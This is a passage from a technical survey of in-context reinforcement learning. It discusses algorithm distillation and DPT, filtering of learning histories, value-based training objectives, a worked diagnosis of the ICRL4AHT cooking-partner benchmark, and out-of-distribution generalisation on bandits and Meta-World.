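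This agrees in direction with the argument about slow histories, but surprisingly, the 2,000-episode schedule worked best. The model's context held 160 transitions, or four full-length episodes, which cover about 0.2% of that schedule's fall in noise. By the arithmetic above, a model should hardly be able to detect such a trend. One possible reason for the result is that the model did not need the trend. Random actions spread evenly over five moves, so even at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the demonstrator's move has a probability of 0.6 and every other move 0.1. A model can therefore remove the noise by working out from the rewards in its context where the key is, then favouring the most probable move. Real source algorithms, however, may favour a wrong move for hundreds of episodes. A model that copies them copies the error, so slow histories probably do more harm there than in AD^ε.

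Stripping out noise would also explain how the models outperformed imperfect demonstrators. When Zisman and colleagues stopped lowering $\varepsilon$ early, so that even the best data stayed noisy, the model's return in the dark room was 14.08 against the demonstrator's 6.36. In Dark Key-to-Door it was 1.74 against 1.0, and in the water maze 0.92 against 0.52. The demonstrator must still succeed sometimes. When it reached only 15% of the best possible score, the data contained very few opened doors, and the model failed to learn to open them.

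Later work weakened the claim that expert-like data cannot produce an in-context learner. Tarasov and colleagues cut learning histories into thirds and trained AD on each third. AD never scored above 0.4 of the expert's level when trained on the first third, where the source algorithm plays badly. It was competitive with stronger methods when trained on the last third, where the source algorithm plays almost perfectly, provided the data covered many tasks. The last third of a real history is probably less uniform than a set of pure expert trajectories, since the source algorithm still explores and sometimes fails. The two results suggest that near-expert data are risky for AD, and that AD needs at least some failed attempts in its training data.

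### Thinning and filtering the histories

Thinning directly addresses slow histories, though it discards data. When Tarasov and colleagues tuned AD, they found that the best thinning factor was 4 in the dark room and in continuous control tasks, and 8 in the key-and-door tasks. But a history thinned too far jumps from poor performance to competence and shows little of the search in between. One can check the result by training on several thinning factors and comparing adaptation gains over a test of fixed length. If thinning was the right remedy, the gain should rise with the factor and then fall, as it did for Zisman and colleagues.

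Some histories contain no improvement at any speed, because the source algorithm got stuck. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, score every history before training and keep the better ones more often. The score has two parts:

$$\text{improvement}=\frac{\bar R+(R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{worst}})}{2R_{\max}},\qquad \text{stability}=1+\frac{\bar R_{\text{drop}}}{R_{\max}}$$

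Here $\bar R$ is the mean return of the history's episodes, $R_{\text{best}}$ and $R_{\text{worst}}$ are its best and worst returns, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest return the task allows. $\bar R_{\text{drop}}$ is the average change from one episode to the next, counting only the falls, so it is negative or zero. The total score $U$ is the improvement plus $\lambda$ times the stability. Within each task, a history then stays in the data with probability

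$$\frac{U-U_{\min}}{U_{\max}-U_{\min}},$$

and the procedure repeats until the data set is back to its original size, so good histories can appear several times.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the task is a dark room with a maximum return of 16. A history whose return rises evenly from 0 to 16 has an improvement score of 0.75, one that stays at 16 scores 0.5, and one that stays at 0 scores 0. All three have a stability of 1. The filter keeps them with probability 1, 0.67 and 0 respectively. It is therefore good at removing failed runs, but it often keeps flat expert runs, which also have no improvement to imitate. An even rise scores 0.75 whether it takes 50 episodes or 5,000, so the filter does little to exclude slow histories. It also does nothing about observations that reveal the task.

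Chen and colleagues applied the filter to AD, to DPT and to DICP, an in-context method that adds planning. On four dark-room environments, it raised mean test return by 8.8% for AD, 11.9% for DPT and 9.1% for DICP. When they replaced 30% of the source agents with random ones, whose histories never improve, the average benefit for AD grew to 27.8%, and it reached 90.7% in the basic dark room. On eight Meta-World tasks, the filter helped AD by 11.7% and DICP by 46.2% on average, though it made almost no difference to AD on one task and to DICP on another. Scoring on improvement alone ($\lambda = 0$) or almost entirely on stability ($\lambda = 1000$) worked less well than a mixture of the two.

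The results come from only three runs per method, but the gains are positive in nearly every comparison. The larger problem is that Chen and colleagues report the mean return over the whole test, which a better fixed policy would also raise. Anyone who uses the filter to fix collapse should compare adaptation gains before and after filtering, and repeat the test with weak episodes in the context. If only the filtered model improves from a weak start, the filter has restored learning. If neither model improves during the test but the filtered one scores higher, the filter has only improved the policy that the model copies.

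### Training for reward instead of for imitation

The arithmetic on slow histories depends on the training target. If the target is the source algorithm's action, then at the halfway point the correct answer is to act rightly half the time. A different target can remove the incentive to reproduce those mistakes. The value-based models of Tarasov and colleagues estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The simplest of their objectives, DQN, minimises

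$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(Q_\theta(s,a)-\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\theta'}(s',a')\big)\Big)^2\right].$$

The inner bracket is the target, which is the reward just received plus the discount factor $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the best next action. $\theta'$ is a slowly changing copy of the weights that keeps the target steady. At test time the model takes the action with the highest estimate. If the source algorithm chose the right action half the time and was rewarded for it, the estimate for that action will be higher than for the wrong one, and the model will choose it every time. Averaging the recent policy is therefore no longer nearly as good as the best answer.

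A method of this kind can fail by overrating actions missing from the data, since it cannot try them during training. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) guards against this by adding a penalty that lowers the value estimates of those actions, while implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns from the better recorded actions without evaluating unrecorded ones. Averaged over the grid-world data sets, the improvement over AD on unseen goals was 28.8% for CQL, 23.7% for IQL and 16.6% for plain DQN. On the grid worlds, Tarasov and colleagues tried 54 settings for AD and at most 18 for each of the others, which favours AD.

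These are areas under the adaptation curve, and we cannot tell a fast learner from a good fixed policy from such a score alone. In Dark Key-to-Door, though, we can work out the highest score possible without memory of earlier episodes. The grid has 81 cells and an episode lasts 50 steps, so the agent visits at most 51 cells and finds the key at most 63% of the time. If it finds the key after $i$ steps, it has only $50-i$ steps left to find the door. Summing over all positions shows that it opens the door in at most 19% of tasks. The expert always does both, so an agent that forgets everything between episodes can reach at most $(0.63+0.19)/2 = 0.41$ of the expert's return. A score well above 0.41 means that the model carried something over from earlier episodes.

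Tarasov and colleagues report scores on unseen key-and-door tasks for models trained on each third of the learning histories, with one history per task:

| Objective | 250 tasks: first third | 250 tasks: middle third | 250 tasks: last third | 1,000 tasks: first third | 1,000 tasks: middle third | 1,000 tasks: last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
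| CQL | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| IQL | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

With 1,000 training tasks, all nine scores are above the ceiling for an agent with no memory, so every model used its record. With 250 tasks, only the models trained on the middle third of the histories, where the source algorithm goes from poor play to close to its final level, scored clearly above the ceiling. The models trained on the last third, where play is almost perfect, scored no better than an agent with no memory could. Return-maximising objectives evidently also need data that include some failure and some progress, although a wider range of tasks reduces this need. AD trained on complete histories for 1,000 tasks scored 0.77, so it had not collapsed to a fixed policy either. In this environment, the new objectives therefore improve on a model that already learned.

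A simpler idea is to keep AD and give it a target return, as in the Decision Transformer. Tarasov and colleagues tried this by setting the target at test time to the highest possible return. AD's score in the key-and-door task fell from 0.77 to 0.75, and the dark-room scores hardly changed. They suspect that a high target discourages the exploration needed in the first episodes.

Value-based objectives do not always help. In the small dark room, with 20 or 40 training goals and one history each, AD was slightly ahead of CQL and IQL. In simulated robot control, the method without protection against actions missing from the training data did worse than AD. When Tarasov and colleagues shuffled the episodes within the histories, the value-based models still beat AD in nearly every comparison, as expected if they depend less on episode order than AD does. Value-based objectives do not help when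 the observation reveals the task, because the model can then estimate $Q$ without its history just as easily as it can predict an action without it.

Theory offers some support for training on reward. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified transformer trained to predict the value of states under a given policy. They proved that weights that make the transformer learn in context can reach the lowest possible training loss. With these weights, the transformer runs temporal-difference learning, adjusting its value estimates layer by layer from the transitions in the context. The proof does not cover choosing actions, and it does not rule out other weights that reach the same loss in another way.

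*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, by Liang and Lai (2026), goes further by changing what the model predicts. Their transformer takes a simple policy's current parameters and a trajectory, and is trained to output the parameters after one update by a standard algorithm. A model that returns the old parameters incurs a loss as large as the whole update, and randomness in the source algorithm's actions cannot hide this. Liang and Lai prove that training converges to the right solution if it starts close enough and the training tasks are varied enough. One condition is that the prediction errors driving the updates vary in every direction. If the value estimates in the data were already exact and the tasks deterministic, those errors would all be zero and the condition would fail, a formal analogue of the problem with expert-only data.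 The model is a single layer of simplified attention on small random tasks, so the result suggests which data are useful but does not guarantee convergence for a large transformer.

### Learning from data that contain no progress

In many settings, the only available data come from mediocre policies that never improved, such as the logs of a hand-written controller. Such data give AD no progress to imitate and DPT no optimal actions to predict. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, a 2026 paper, proposes the Decision Importance Transformer for this case. It uses a fixed number of transitions per task, all from a suboptimal behaviour policy, with no labels for the optimal action. For each task, it defines the value $V^b(s)$ as the expected discounted reward from state $s$ under the behaviour policy.

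With such a value, one can ask of each recorded action whether it did better or worse than the behaviour policy usually does. Tarasov and colleagues use this comparison when they train IQL on continuous actions. They weight the imitation loss for each action by

$$e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the weighting favours good actions. With $\beta = 3$, an action worth 0.5 more than the average gets a weight of 4.5, and one worth 0.5 less gets 0.22. The model still imitates, but it imitates the good decisions about twenty times as strongly as the bad ones, so a record of constant mediocrity can still teach it something better than mediocrity.

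This kind of weighting removes the need for an improving source algorithm, so it addresses the shortage of progress in the data. But if every trajectory fails at the same point, as with the demonstrators that almost never opened the door, no recorded action there is good and no weighting can help. The model may also learn one decent average policy for all tasks and play it without reading its record.

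A tester can check for the second risk by comparing the model with the behaviour policy on held-out tasks from a cold start. Beating the behaviour policy in the first episode shows only that the weighting produced a better policy. The model is learning in context if its return keeps rising after that and the rise disappears when the tester replaces the model's record with one from a different task.

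## A worked diagnosis: cooking with unknown partners

This section applies the checks described so far to one complete case, the ICRL4AHT benchmark, which Jing and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. AHT stands for ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without being able to agree on anything beforehand. They concluded that AD and DPT do not adapt to such a partner and often do worse than an agent that moves at random. The published returns support the first conclusion, but the comparison with random play is weaker than it looks, and an important reference run is missing.

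### The kitchen, the partners and the data

OvercookedV2 is a grid-world kitchen for two cooks. They put three ingredients in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup on a plate and carry it to a serving hatch. A correct soup adds 20 to the team's reward and a wrong one subtracts 20. Each kitchen has two recipes, three of one ingredient or three of another, and the game draws a new target recipe after every correct delivery. In some kitchens a cook has to press a button to see the current recipe, and each press subtracts 5. Each cook sees only the 5 by 5 patch around itself. The model controls one cook, and the other cook's policy is the hidden part of the task, just as the goal cell is the hidden part of the dark room task.

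Jing and colleagues used 80 training partners per kitchen, produced by four reinforcement learning methods that aim for varied teammates. A new PPO agent learned from scratch with each partner for 60 million steps, spread across 1,024 parallel copies of the kitchen. They recorded the first 100 of the 400 steps in each episode, which gave 1,024 histories of 146 episodes per partner, and kept the best 128. That leaves about 150 million transitions per kitchen.

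The test partners are scripted, in four families of five variants each. The recipe-follower gets the least done on its own. The territorial cook keeps to its own part of the kitchen, and some variants block passages or hardly act. The assembly-line cook specialises in one stage, and the greedy cook picks whichever useful job scores highest at that moment. The partner track uses six familiar kitchens, and the layout track uses two new ones. Each model plays 100 episodes with each variant.

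### What the returns show

These are the mean returns over the four partner families:

| Kitchen | AD | DPT | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coord simple | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| Coord ring | 13.0 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Test simple | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| Test wide | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| Demo simple | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Demo wide | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| **Partner track, mean** | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
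| Asymmetric advantages, right | 4.4 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Cramped room, down | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| **Layout track, mean** | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

The figures come from the paper's tables because its running text misattributes several of them. For example, the text reports partner-track averages of 12.4 for DPT and 5.5 for random play, but in the table 12.4 is the random agent's score in Demo simple and 5.5 is AD's score in Demo wide.

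AD and DPT match or beat the random agent in five of the six familiar kitchens. Test wide alone lowers their averages to the random agent's level. Without it, the means would be 11.3 for AD, 12.0 for DPT and 8.9 for the random agent.

However, the five good results deserve little credit. In four of those kitchens, AD and DPT have identical averages because the greedy cook supplies more than three quarters of each average, which hides any difference between the agents paired with it. Both models score exactly 40, or two soups per episode, with the greedy cook, but a random agent scores between 35 and 40 with the same cook. Both models score exactly 0 with the recipe-follower and the territorial cook.

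Even the lead over random play probably has little to do with cooking. In Coord simple, the random agent scores 4.6, 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8 below DPT with the four partner families, so the gap barely depends on the partner. One accidental press of the recipe button per episode would lower the score by 5. Test simple has no button, and the gap there is close to zero. Most likely, the trained models had learned not to press the button and otherwise added nothing to what the partner did alone. An agent that stood still might have scored the same, so it would have been a better baseline than a random one.

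Demo wide is the exception, since the models do help there. The greedy cook earns 0.8 beside a random agent, but 10.8 beside AD and 11.5 beside DPT.

In Test wide, both models do harm with every partner family. With the recipe-follower, AD scores −18.0 and DPT −23.4, while the random agent scores 0.0. The description of Test wide includes no recipe button, so the losses must come from wrong soups. A score of −18 means about nine more wrong deliveries than correct ones in every ten episodes. The trained models have learned to cook and serve, whereas the random agent probably avoids these losses only because it hardly ever finishes a soup.

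This is the clearest sign that they do not learn from their record. If each delivery lowered its score by 20, a model could return to a score of zero by no longer delivering, even without a model of its partner. Yet the adaptation curves are flat in almost every pairing. The adaptation gain, computed from the first and last 20 episodes, is small on average for every method on both tracks.

Slow histories do not explain AD's poor result here, although they can make a faithful imitator look like a failure. If the PPO agent's return rose evenly over its 146 episodes, a perfect imitator would gain $80/146$, or 55%, of PPO's total improvement in an 80-episode test.

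On the layout track, much of the random agent's lead comes from one pairing. In Cramped room, down, a kitchen of 5 by 4 cells, the greedy cook earns 17.9 beside a random agent, 3.3 beside AD and 2.3 beside DPT, presumably because the trained models get in its way. Each layout-track model had trained in only one kitchen, which for this test was a version of the same room with the pot at the top instead of the bottom. A model can't learn from such data that kitchens can differ, so the track gives little evidence of what a model trained in varied kitchens could do.

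### What the ablations rule out

Jing and colleagues tested five explanations for the flat curves. One was that the models saw too little of their partner through the 5 by 5 window, so the researchers added the partner's true last action to every step of the record. In Test wide, the mean return rose from −7.9 to −3.6 for AD and from −15.9 to −11.8 for DPT, and AD's score with the recipe-follower rose from −18.0 to −2.2. On the layout track, AD's score fell from 2.6 to −0.5. The curves stayed flat throughout. Missing information about the partner's actions therefore explains part of the poor performance in Test wide but not the lack of learning.

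The context might also have been too short. The default is 500 transitions, or five recorded episodes out of 146, which covers very little of PPO's progress. In the main ablation, varying the context from 250 to 2,000 transitions had no consistent effect. A further test extended it to 10,000 transitions, about two thirds of a whole history. In Test wide, AD scored −7.9 with 500 transitions, −7.6 with 1,000 and −8.8 with 2,000, while DPT improved from −15.9 to −13.8 and then −8.7. Neither did much better with more than 2,000. Longer contexts evidently made DPT less harmful, but neither model learned in context. This is evidence against a short context as the main cause, and against slow histories too, provided the models were also trained with the longer contexts.

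The next experiment increased model size and training time together, from 4 layers of width 256 trained for 20,000 steps to 12 layers of width 768 trained for 100,000. Scores rose modestly on the partner track and barely on the layout track, and the curves remained flat. The experiment cannot separate the effects of size and training time, but it makes a shortage of both an unlikely cause. Undertraining was already unlikely because even the smallest AD model, with a batch of 1,024 contexts per step, processed the equivalent of its whole dataset about 68 times.

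Replacing the transformer's memory with a recurrent network changed AD's mean from −7.9 to −6.5 in Test wide, from 5.5 to 6.0 in Demo wide, from 4.4 to 4.7 in the asymmetric kitchen and from 0.8 to 0.5 in the cramped one. These changes are small compared with the spread between partners, so the fault is not specific to transformers.

The last possible cause was imitation. An offline version of AMAGO, trained on the same data to maximise return, scored 8.3 on the partner track and 3.4 on the layout track, close to AD on both, and it adapted no better. So replacing action prediction with a return-maximising objective is not enough to improve adaptation. However, this version could not gather its own experience during training, as the original AMAGO does, so the result does not cover agents that practise with partners while they learn.

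### What the ablations leave open

All five experiments use the same partners, recorded episodes and kitchens. Their results make a cause in the model less likely, but the cause may be in the data, as it often is in fixed-policy collapse.

If one way of cooking works well with all 80 learned partners, a model can predict PPO's actions without identifying its partner. Jing and colleagues show that scripted and learned partners usually choose different actions in more than half of the states, but partners that act differently can still call for the same response. A more direct check is to pair the best response to one training partner with another training partner. If the return hardly drops, training did little to make the model use its record.

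The filter on the histories may also do less than it seems to. It scores each history by

$$\bar R_{\text{end}}+(\bar R_{\text{end}}-\bar R_{\text{start}}),$$

where the two averages cover roughly the first and last tenth of its episodes. But the 1,024 histories for a partner come from a single training run, in which every copy of the kitchen uses the same policy at any given moment. The differences between them are therefore mostly luck. Picking the steepest histories favours those with a lucky end and an unlucky start, which makes the improvement look larger without adding any change in behaviour that a model could copy.

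The recordings also stop at step 100. Jing and colleagues equate 2,000 transitions with about 20 episodes, which suggests that test episodes last about 100 steps too. If they ran for the full 400 steps, three quarters of each would come after the last recorded step.

DPT also has no memory of the current episode, which kept it from finding the door in the key-and-door experiments. This matters more in a kitchen where the agent can't see most of the room.

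To find out whether unfamiliar scripts were the whole problem, Jing and colleagues also tested AD and DPT in familiar kitchens with learned partners held out of training. Returns were moderately better than with scripted cooks, but the models still did not improve strongly during the test. This is stronger evidence against the models than the main comparison, because PPO had reached a mean return of about 40 with partners of this kind, so the tasks were evidently solvable.

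For the scripted cooks we do not know how much was achievable, because Jing and colleagues report no best-response agent, one trained to do as well as possible with a particular partner. A zero with a cook that blocks the only passage may be the best possible score, and a zero with an idle cook may be a plain failure. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark study for ad hoc teamwork, reports a ratio that tells these cases apart:

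$$\text{normalised return}=\frac{\text{agent's return with the partner}}{\text{best response's return with the same partner}}$$

An agent that earns 10 scores 0.25 if its partner allows at most 40, and 1 if its partner allows at most 10. The best response has to be estimated, and in the *JaxAHT* experiments agents trained with many partners sometimes beat the PPO agent trained only with the partner being tested. A tester should therefore divide by the best return that any agent has achieved with that partner, and should not conclude from one failed PPO run that no agent can do well with it.

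### Agents that do adapt to a cooking partner

Two other studies suggest that the failure is not inherent in cooking with strangers. The *JaxAHT* study also covers agents that train with a varied set of partners and infer a compact description of the current partner from the interaction so far. One of them, MeLIBA, clearly beat plain PPO in both kitchens tested in the original version of Overcooked. This kind of partner modelling barely helped in a foraging game and hurt performance in a small version of the card game Hanabi. The proposed explanation is that Overcooked requires the two cooks to take complementary roles, so the right response depends heavily on the partner. ICRL4AHT has no partner-modelling agent of this kind among its baselines.

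*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the ICRL4AHT setting with a transformer trained much like DPT. Each training partner had a hidden preference for certain events, such as picking up an onion or putting down a dish, and PPO was used to train a best response alongside it. The transformer learned to predict the best response's action from a record of the pair's play. It could also receive the last few states of the current episode, which eases the memory problem of plain DPT. At test time, with its weights frozen, it met new partners from the same generator, and its return rose over the first ten episodes. The gains were small in kitchens where the cooks can work mostly apart. In four kitchens that demand more coordination, CooT earned 51% to 60% of the best response's return, compared with 26% to 36% for a model that imitated expert play without modelling the partner.

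The comparison with ICRL4AHT is imperfect because CooT learned from best responses instead of learning histories, its test partners resembled its training partners, and it played the original Overcooked, where a cook can see the whole kitchen. Still, CooT's improvement from episode to episode counts against Jing and colleagues' broad conclusion that sequence models struggle to infer a partner's policy whatever their design or training objective. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that none of the models they trained on these histories adapted.

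Two additions to ICRL4AHT would show what kind of failure this is. The first is to train a best response to every scripted cook. In each kitchen, this would take 20 PPO runs, compared with the 80 that produced the training histories, and would separate pairings where no policy could do well from those where the learner missed a good response. The second is the swapped-record control, which gives the learner a record from a different partner. It requires no training and is best run in Demo wide, where AD and DPT do help.

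## Testing on tasks unlike the training tasks

ICRL4AHT's partner and layout tracks both measure generalisation, but a model could pass one and fail the other. A claim that a model generalises therefore means little unless we know what was new about the test tasks.

### Five kinds of novelty

| What is new | In a dark room | In a published test |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The reward is in a cell that no training task used | New target positions for a robot arm (Meta-World ML1) |
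| The physics | Moves sometimes slip sideways | Simulated robots under 10% more or less gravity |
| The combination of known rules | The key now opens a box, and the box holds the key to the door | New trees of rules in XLand-MiniGrid |
| The task family | The agent must push a block to the goal, but in training it only ever walked there | Five held-out manipulation tasks (Meta-World ML45) |
| The action or observation format | Each action is now a sequence of three moves | Bandits with more arms than any in training |

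The rows are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. A new goal changes a single unknown, and training has usually covered many goals close to it. A new combination of rules requires more inference, but each rule is familiar. A new family may require a movement the model has never had to produce. With a new format, the model may be unable to output the right action, because the last layer of an ordinary model has one output for each training action.

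The order isn't strict. Slightly different physics often requires nearly the same behaviour, so a fixed policy may pass that test without learning anything. Renumbering the five moves of the dark room would hardly trouble a person who could experiment, but this kind of change lowers AD's success rate.

In their 2025 survey, Moeini and colleagues describe strong out-of-distribution generalisation. Most test tasks in the original AD and DPT papers belong in the first row of the table. The main exception is AD's bandit test, in which the good arms moved from odd to even numbers, but this shift was easier than it sounds. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of shift and describes it in detail. In 95% of its training bandits, each odd-numbered arm had a reward probability between 0.5 and 1, and each even-numbered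 arm had one between 0 and 0.5. In the other 5%, the even-numbered arms had the higher range.

A learner that knew these proportions would start with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the odd arms. An odd arm gives no reward 25% of the time on average if the odd arms are the good ones, and 75% of the time if they are not, so each failure on an untried odd arm divides the odds by 3. Three such failures turn 19 to 1 into 19 to 27, and the even arms become the better bet. The learner could make this switch because bandits with good even arms were rare in training but not absent.

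### Why a learner cannot reach a task it gives no weight

At its best, DPT weighs the training tasks by how well each one fits the record. If $w_k$ is the share of task $k$ in training and $D$ is the record, Bayes' rule gives task $k$ the weight

$$P(k\mid D)=\frac{w_k\,P(D\mid k)}{\sum_j w_j\,P(D\mid j)} .$$

If $w_k=0$, the result is 0 whatever $D$ contains.

Suppose there are three buttons, A, B and C. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other two each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. The good button is A in half of the training tasks and B in the other half. In the test task it is C.

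The learner starts with equal weights on A and B. If it presses A first, it usually gets nothing. This outcome is nine times as likely if B is the good button, so the weight on B rises to 0.9 and the learner probably presses B next. B usually fails too, and the weights return to equal. The learner goes back and forth between A and B and earns 0.1 per press, although C would earn 0.9. It never tries C, because C is not the best button in any task to which it gives weight.

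Filling the context with a hundred successful presses of C would not shift the weights, because a success on C has a probability of 0.1 whether the good button is A or B.

Now suppose C is the good button in 1% of the training tasks, and A and B in 49.5% each. After $n$ failures on each of A and B, the odds on C are $9^n/99$, so the probability that C is the good button is 0.08 after one failure on each, 0.45 after two and 0.88 after three. The learner therefore needs a few extra presses when it gives C a small prior weight, but it fails the whole task when that weight is zero.

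The argument applies most directly to DPT and memory-based meta-reinforcement learning, which train a model only to do well on the training tasks. It applies less to AD, because AD imitates a source algorithm that may have no information about which tasks are common. Thompson sampling, for instance, normally starts with the same prior for every button. Given a record with a hundred successes on C, it would press C, and a model that had learned to imitate it might do the same.

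A result from Sinii and colleagues fits this. They also tested their model, a variant of AD, on bandits where each arm's reward probability could be anything from 0 to 1. In every training bandit, the odd-numbered arms all gave a reward more than half the time and the even-numbered arms all less than half, or the reverse. A uniformly drawn ten-armed bandit has a 1 in 512 chance of fitting this pattern, so nearly all the test bandits of that size could not have appeared in training. The model still performed close to Thompson sampling, the algorithm it had imitated.

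AD loses this advantage when the record does not determine the source algorithm's next action. For example, an ordinary agent learning to control a robot arm chooses actions using its weights, which the record does not contain. The model then has to predict what the agent would do next from what other agents did on similar training tasks, and there may be no training tasks similar to the new one.

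Real networks only approximate Bayesian inference, as Chen, Du and colleagues found when they tested DPT on bandits. On tasks unlike its training tasks, a network could therefore do better or worse than the formula predicts, and only experiments can show which.

### Evidence from supervised learning

Supervised in-context learning allows a cleaner experiment because the model is given examples of inputs and outputs and does not have to explore. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers from scratch with the GPT-2 architecture, one only on linear functions of 20 variables, one only on quadratic functions and one only on small neural networks. Each model reached almost zero error on new functions from its own class. On functions from a different class, its error approached that of a model from its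 training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. For example, a transformer trained on linear functions fits quadratic data with roughly the best linear function.

Ordinary linear regression has a well-known weakness, which is that it can make large errors when the number of examples equals the number of unknowns. The transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions also had a spike in error at exactly 20 examples when tested on an unfamiliar class of functions.

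Wang and colleagues also trained a model on all three classes and tested it on four others, such as cubic functions and square roots. It did about as well as the best of the three specialised models, so the mixed training had taught it to choose the most suitable class it knew. For a simplified case, linear regression with tasks from several clusters, they describe the choice with a formula:

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta}=\frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\;e^{\Psi_\mu+\Psi_w}$$

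Here $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ are the shares of two clusters in training, and the versions with tildes are their weights after the model has read the context. $\Psi_\mu$ grows when the test inputs look more like those of cluster $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, $\Psi_w$ is at least zero when $\alpha$ fits the examples better than $\beta$. The exponential can multiply a small share many times over, but a share of zero stays at zero, as with button C.

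They found a similar limit in Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model. Given examples in its context, the model had to assign words to ten labels according to a random rule, and its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the same words recurred in the context, so that it could look up the answer. A small transformer trained on the task solved it, so the task was learnable. This matters for agents with a prompted start, because they can also score well by looking up what a demonstrator did.

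Models can sometimes generalise to tasks that had zero probability in training. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, studied linear regression tasks whose inputs and weights lie in low-dimensional subspaces, and measured novelty as the angle between the training and test subspaces. They proved that a single layer of linear attention trained on a union of subspaces can generalise at every angle, even in regions with no training tasks. Training on tasks from a single Gaussian distribution left an error that depended on the angle. Their experiments with GPT-2 were consistent with these results.

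*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes a similar threshold. It trained transformers on linear functions whose weight vectors lay within a certain angle of a fixed axis. Once that angle reached about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on weight vectors in every direction, even though covering every direction in training would have taken 180 degrees. They had probably learned a linear regression procedure that works for any weight vector, much as AD can learn a procedure from Thompson sampling. Varied training seems to favour learning such a procedure over memorizing individual tasks.

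Two differences limit how far the regression results apply to reinforcement learning. First, a regression model is given informative examples, but an agent has to collect its own, and an agent that gives no weight to C will not collect any evidence about C. The failures should therefore carry over more readily than the successes. Second, the angle between linear functions measures how far a new one is from the old ones. Nobody has defined an angle between closing a box and unlocking a door, so we cannot say how many manipulation tasks would correspond to 120 degrees.

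Adding unusual tasks to the training set also has a drawback. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives a trade-off for training distributions with heavier tails, which contain more extreme tasks. Heavier tails help a model identify the right task at test time, especially after a shift, but they harm generalisation when training data are limited.

### Meta-World and the shortage of tasks

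Meta-World lets researchers compare new goals with new task families on the same robot arm. In ML1, the task is familiar and only the target position is new. In ML45, the five held-out tasks are picking an object out of a bin, closing a box, locking a door, unlocking a door and inserting an object by hand.

In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) explain why ML45 is so hard by separating tasks from variants. Two levels of one platform game are variants of a task, while two different games are different tasks. In Meta-World, target positions are variants, which an agent can tell apart only through rewards. An agent that has learned the 45 training tasks can recognise which one it faces much more easily, since one look at the objects on the table may be enough to distinguish opening a door from moving a block.

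Grigsby and colleagues consider it unrealistic to learn how to adapt to a new task from only 45 training tasks without additional assumptions. An agent can practise on thousands of target positions, but it has only 45 examples of what a task can be. The button example illustrates this shortage, which is worse in ML10, with only ten training tasks. A model that fails the five held-out tasks may therefore be a good learner that was trained on too few tasks, so its score can't support the claim that in-context reinforcement learning does not work.

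One remedy is to train on many more tasks, either by combining existing environments or by generating new ones, as AnyMDP does for OmniRL, but Grigsby and colleagues argue that this causes an optimisation problem long before there are enough tasks for adaptation to emerge. Agents like AMAGO train their value estimate $Q$ on its squared error from a target $y$, as DQN does. Suppose one task has returns of about 1,000 and another of about 10, and the estimates are 10% off in both. The squared errors are 10,000 and 1, so the first task determines almost all of each update. The usual policy loss also grows with $Q$, so it too favours tasks with large returns.

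Rescaling the rewards beforehand does not fully solve this, because the agent learns easy tasks sooner and their values grow while those of other tasks are still near zero. A standard remedy is to keep a separate scale for each task, but this requires task labels. Grigsby and colleagues avoid using labels because they want agents that can train on large, unlabelled collections.

Their solution is to turn both losses into classification. They divide the range of possible values into bins and train the network to predict the bins. With bins at 7 and 8, a target of 7.3 becomes a probability of 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second. A transformation similar to a logarithm compresses the values beforehand, so a modest number of bins can cover returns of very different sizes. The same relative error then produces a similar loss in every task. For the policy, they use

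$$-\,\mathbb{1}\Big\{Q(h_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(h_t,a')>0\Big\}\,\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ summarises the history. The indicator is 1 if the recorded action looks better than the policy's average choice and 0 otherwise. The policy imitates the action in the first case and ignores it in the second. An action that is better by 0.5 counts as much as one that is better by 500.

Grigsby and colleagues report significant improvements from this design on ML45 and on four other collections, which include Atari games and memory tasks. The result supports their claim that uneven reward scales cause part of the difficulty of multi-task training. The design makes larger training sets usable but does not supply the missing tasks. AD and DPT predict actions, so their losses do not grow with returns, and their failures on ML45 need another explanation.

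### From Vintix to Vintix II

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained *Vintix*, an AD model with 300 million parameters, on 87 tasks from four collections. They produced the histories by gradually reducing noise, as in AD^ε, but because the actions were continuous, they mixed the demonstrator's action with a random one instead of choosing one or the other.

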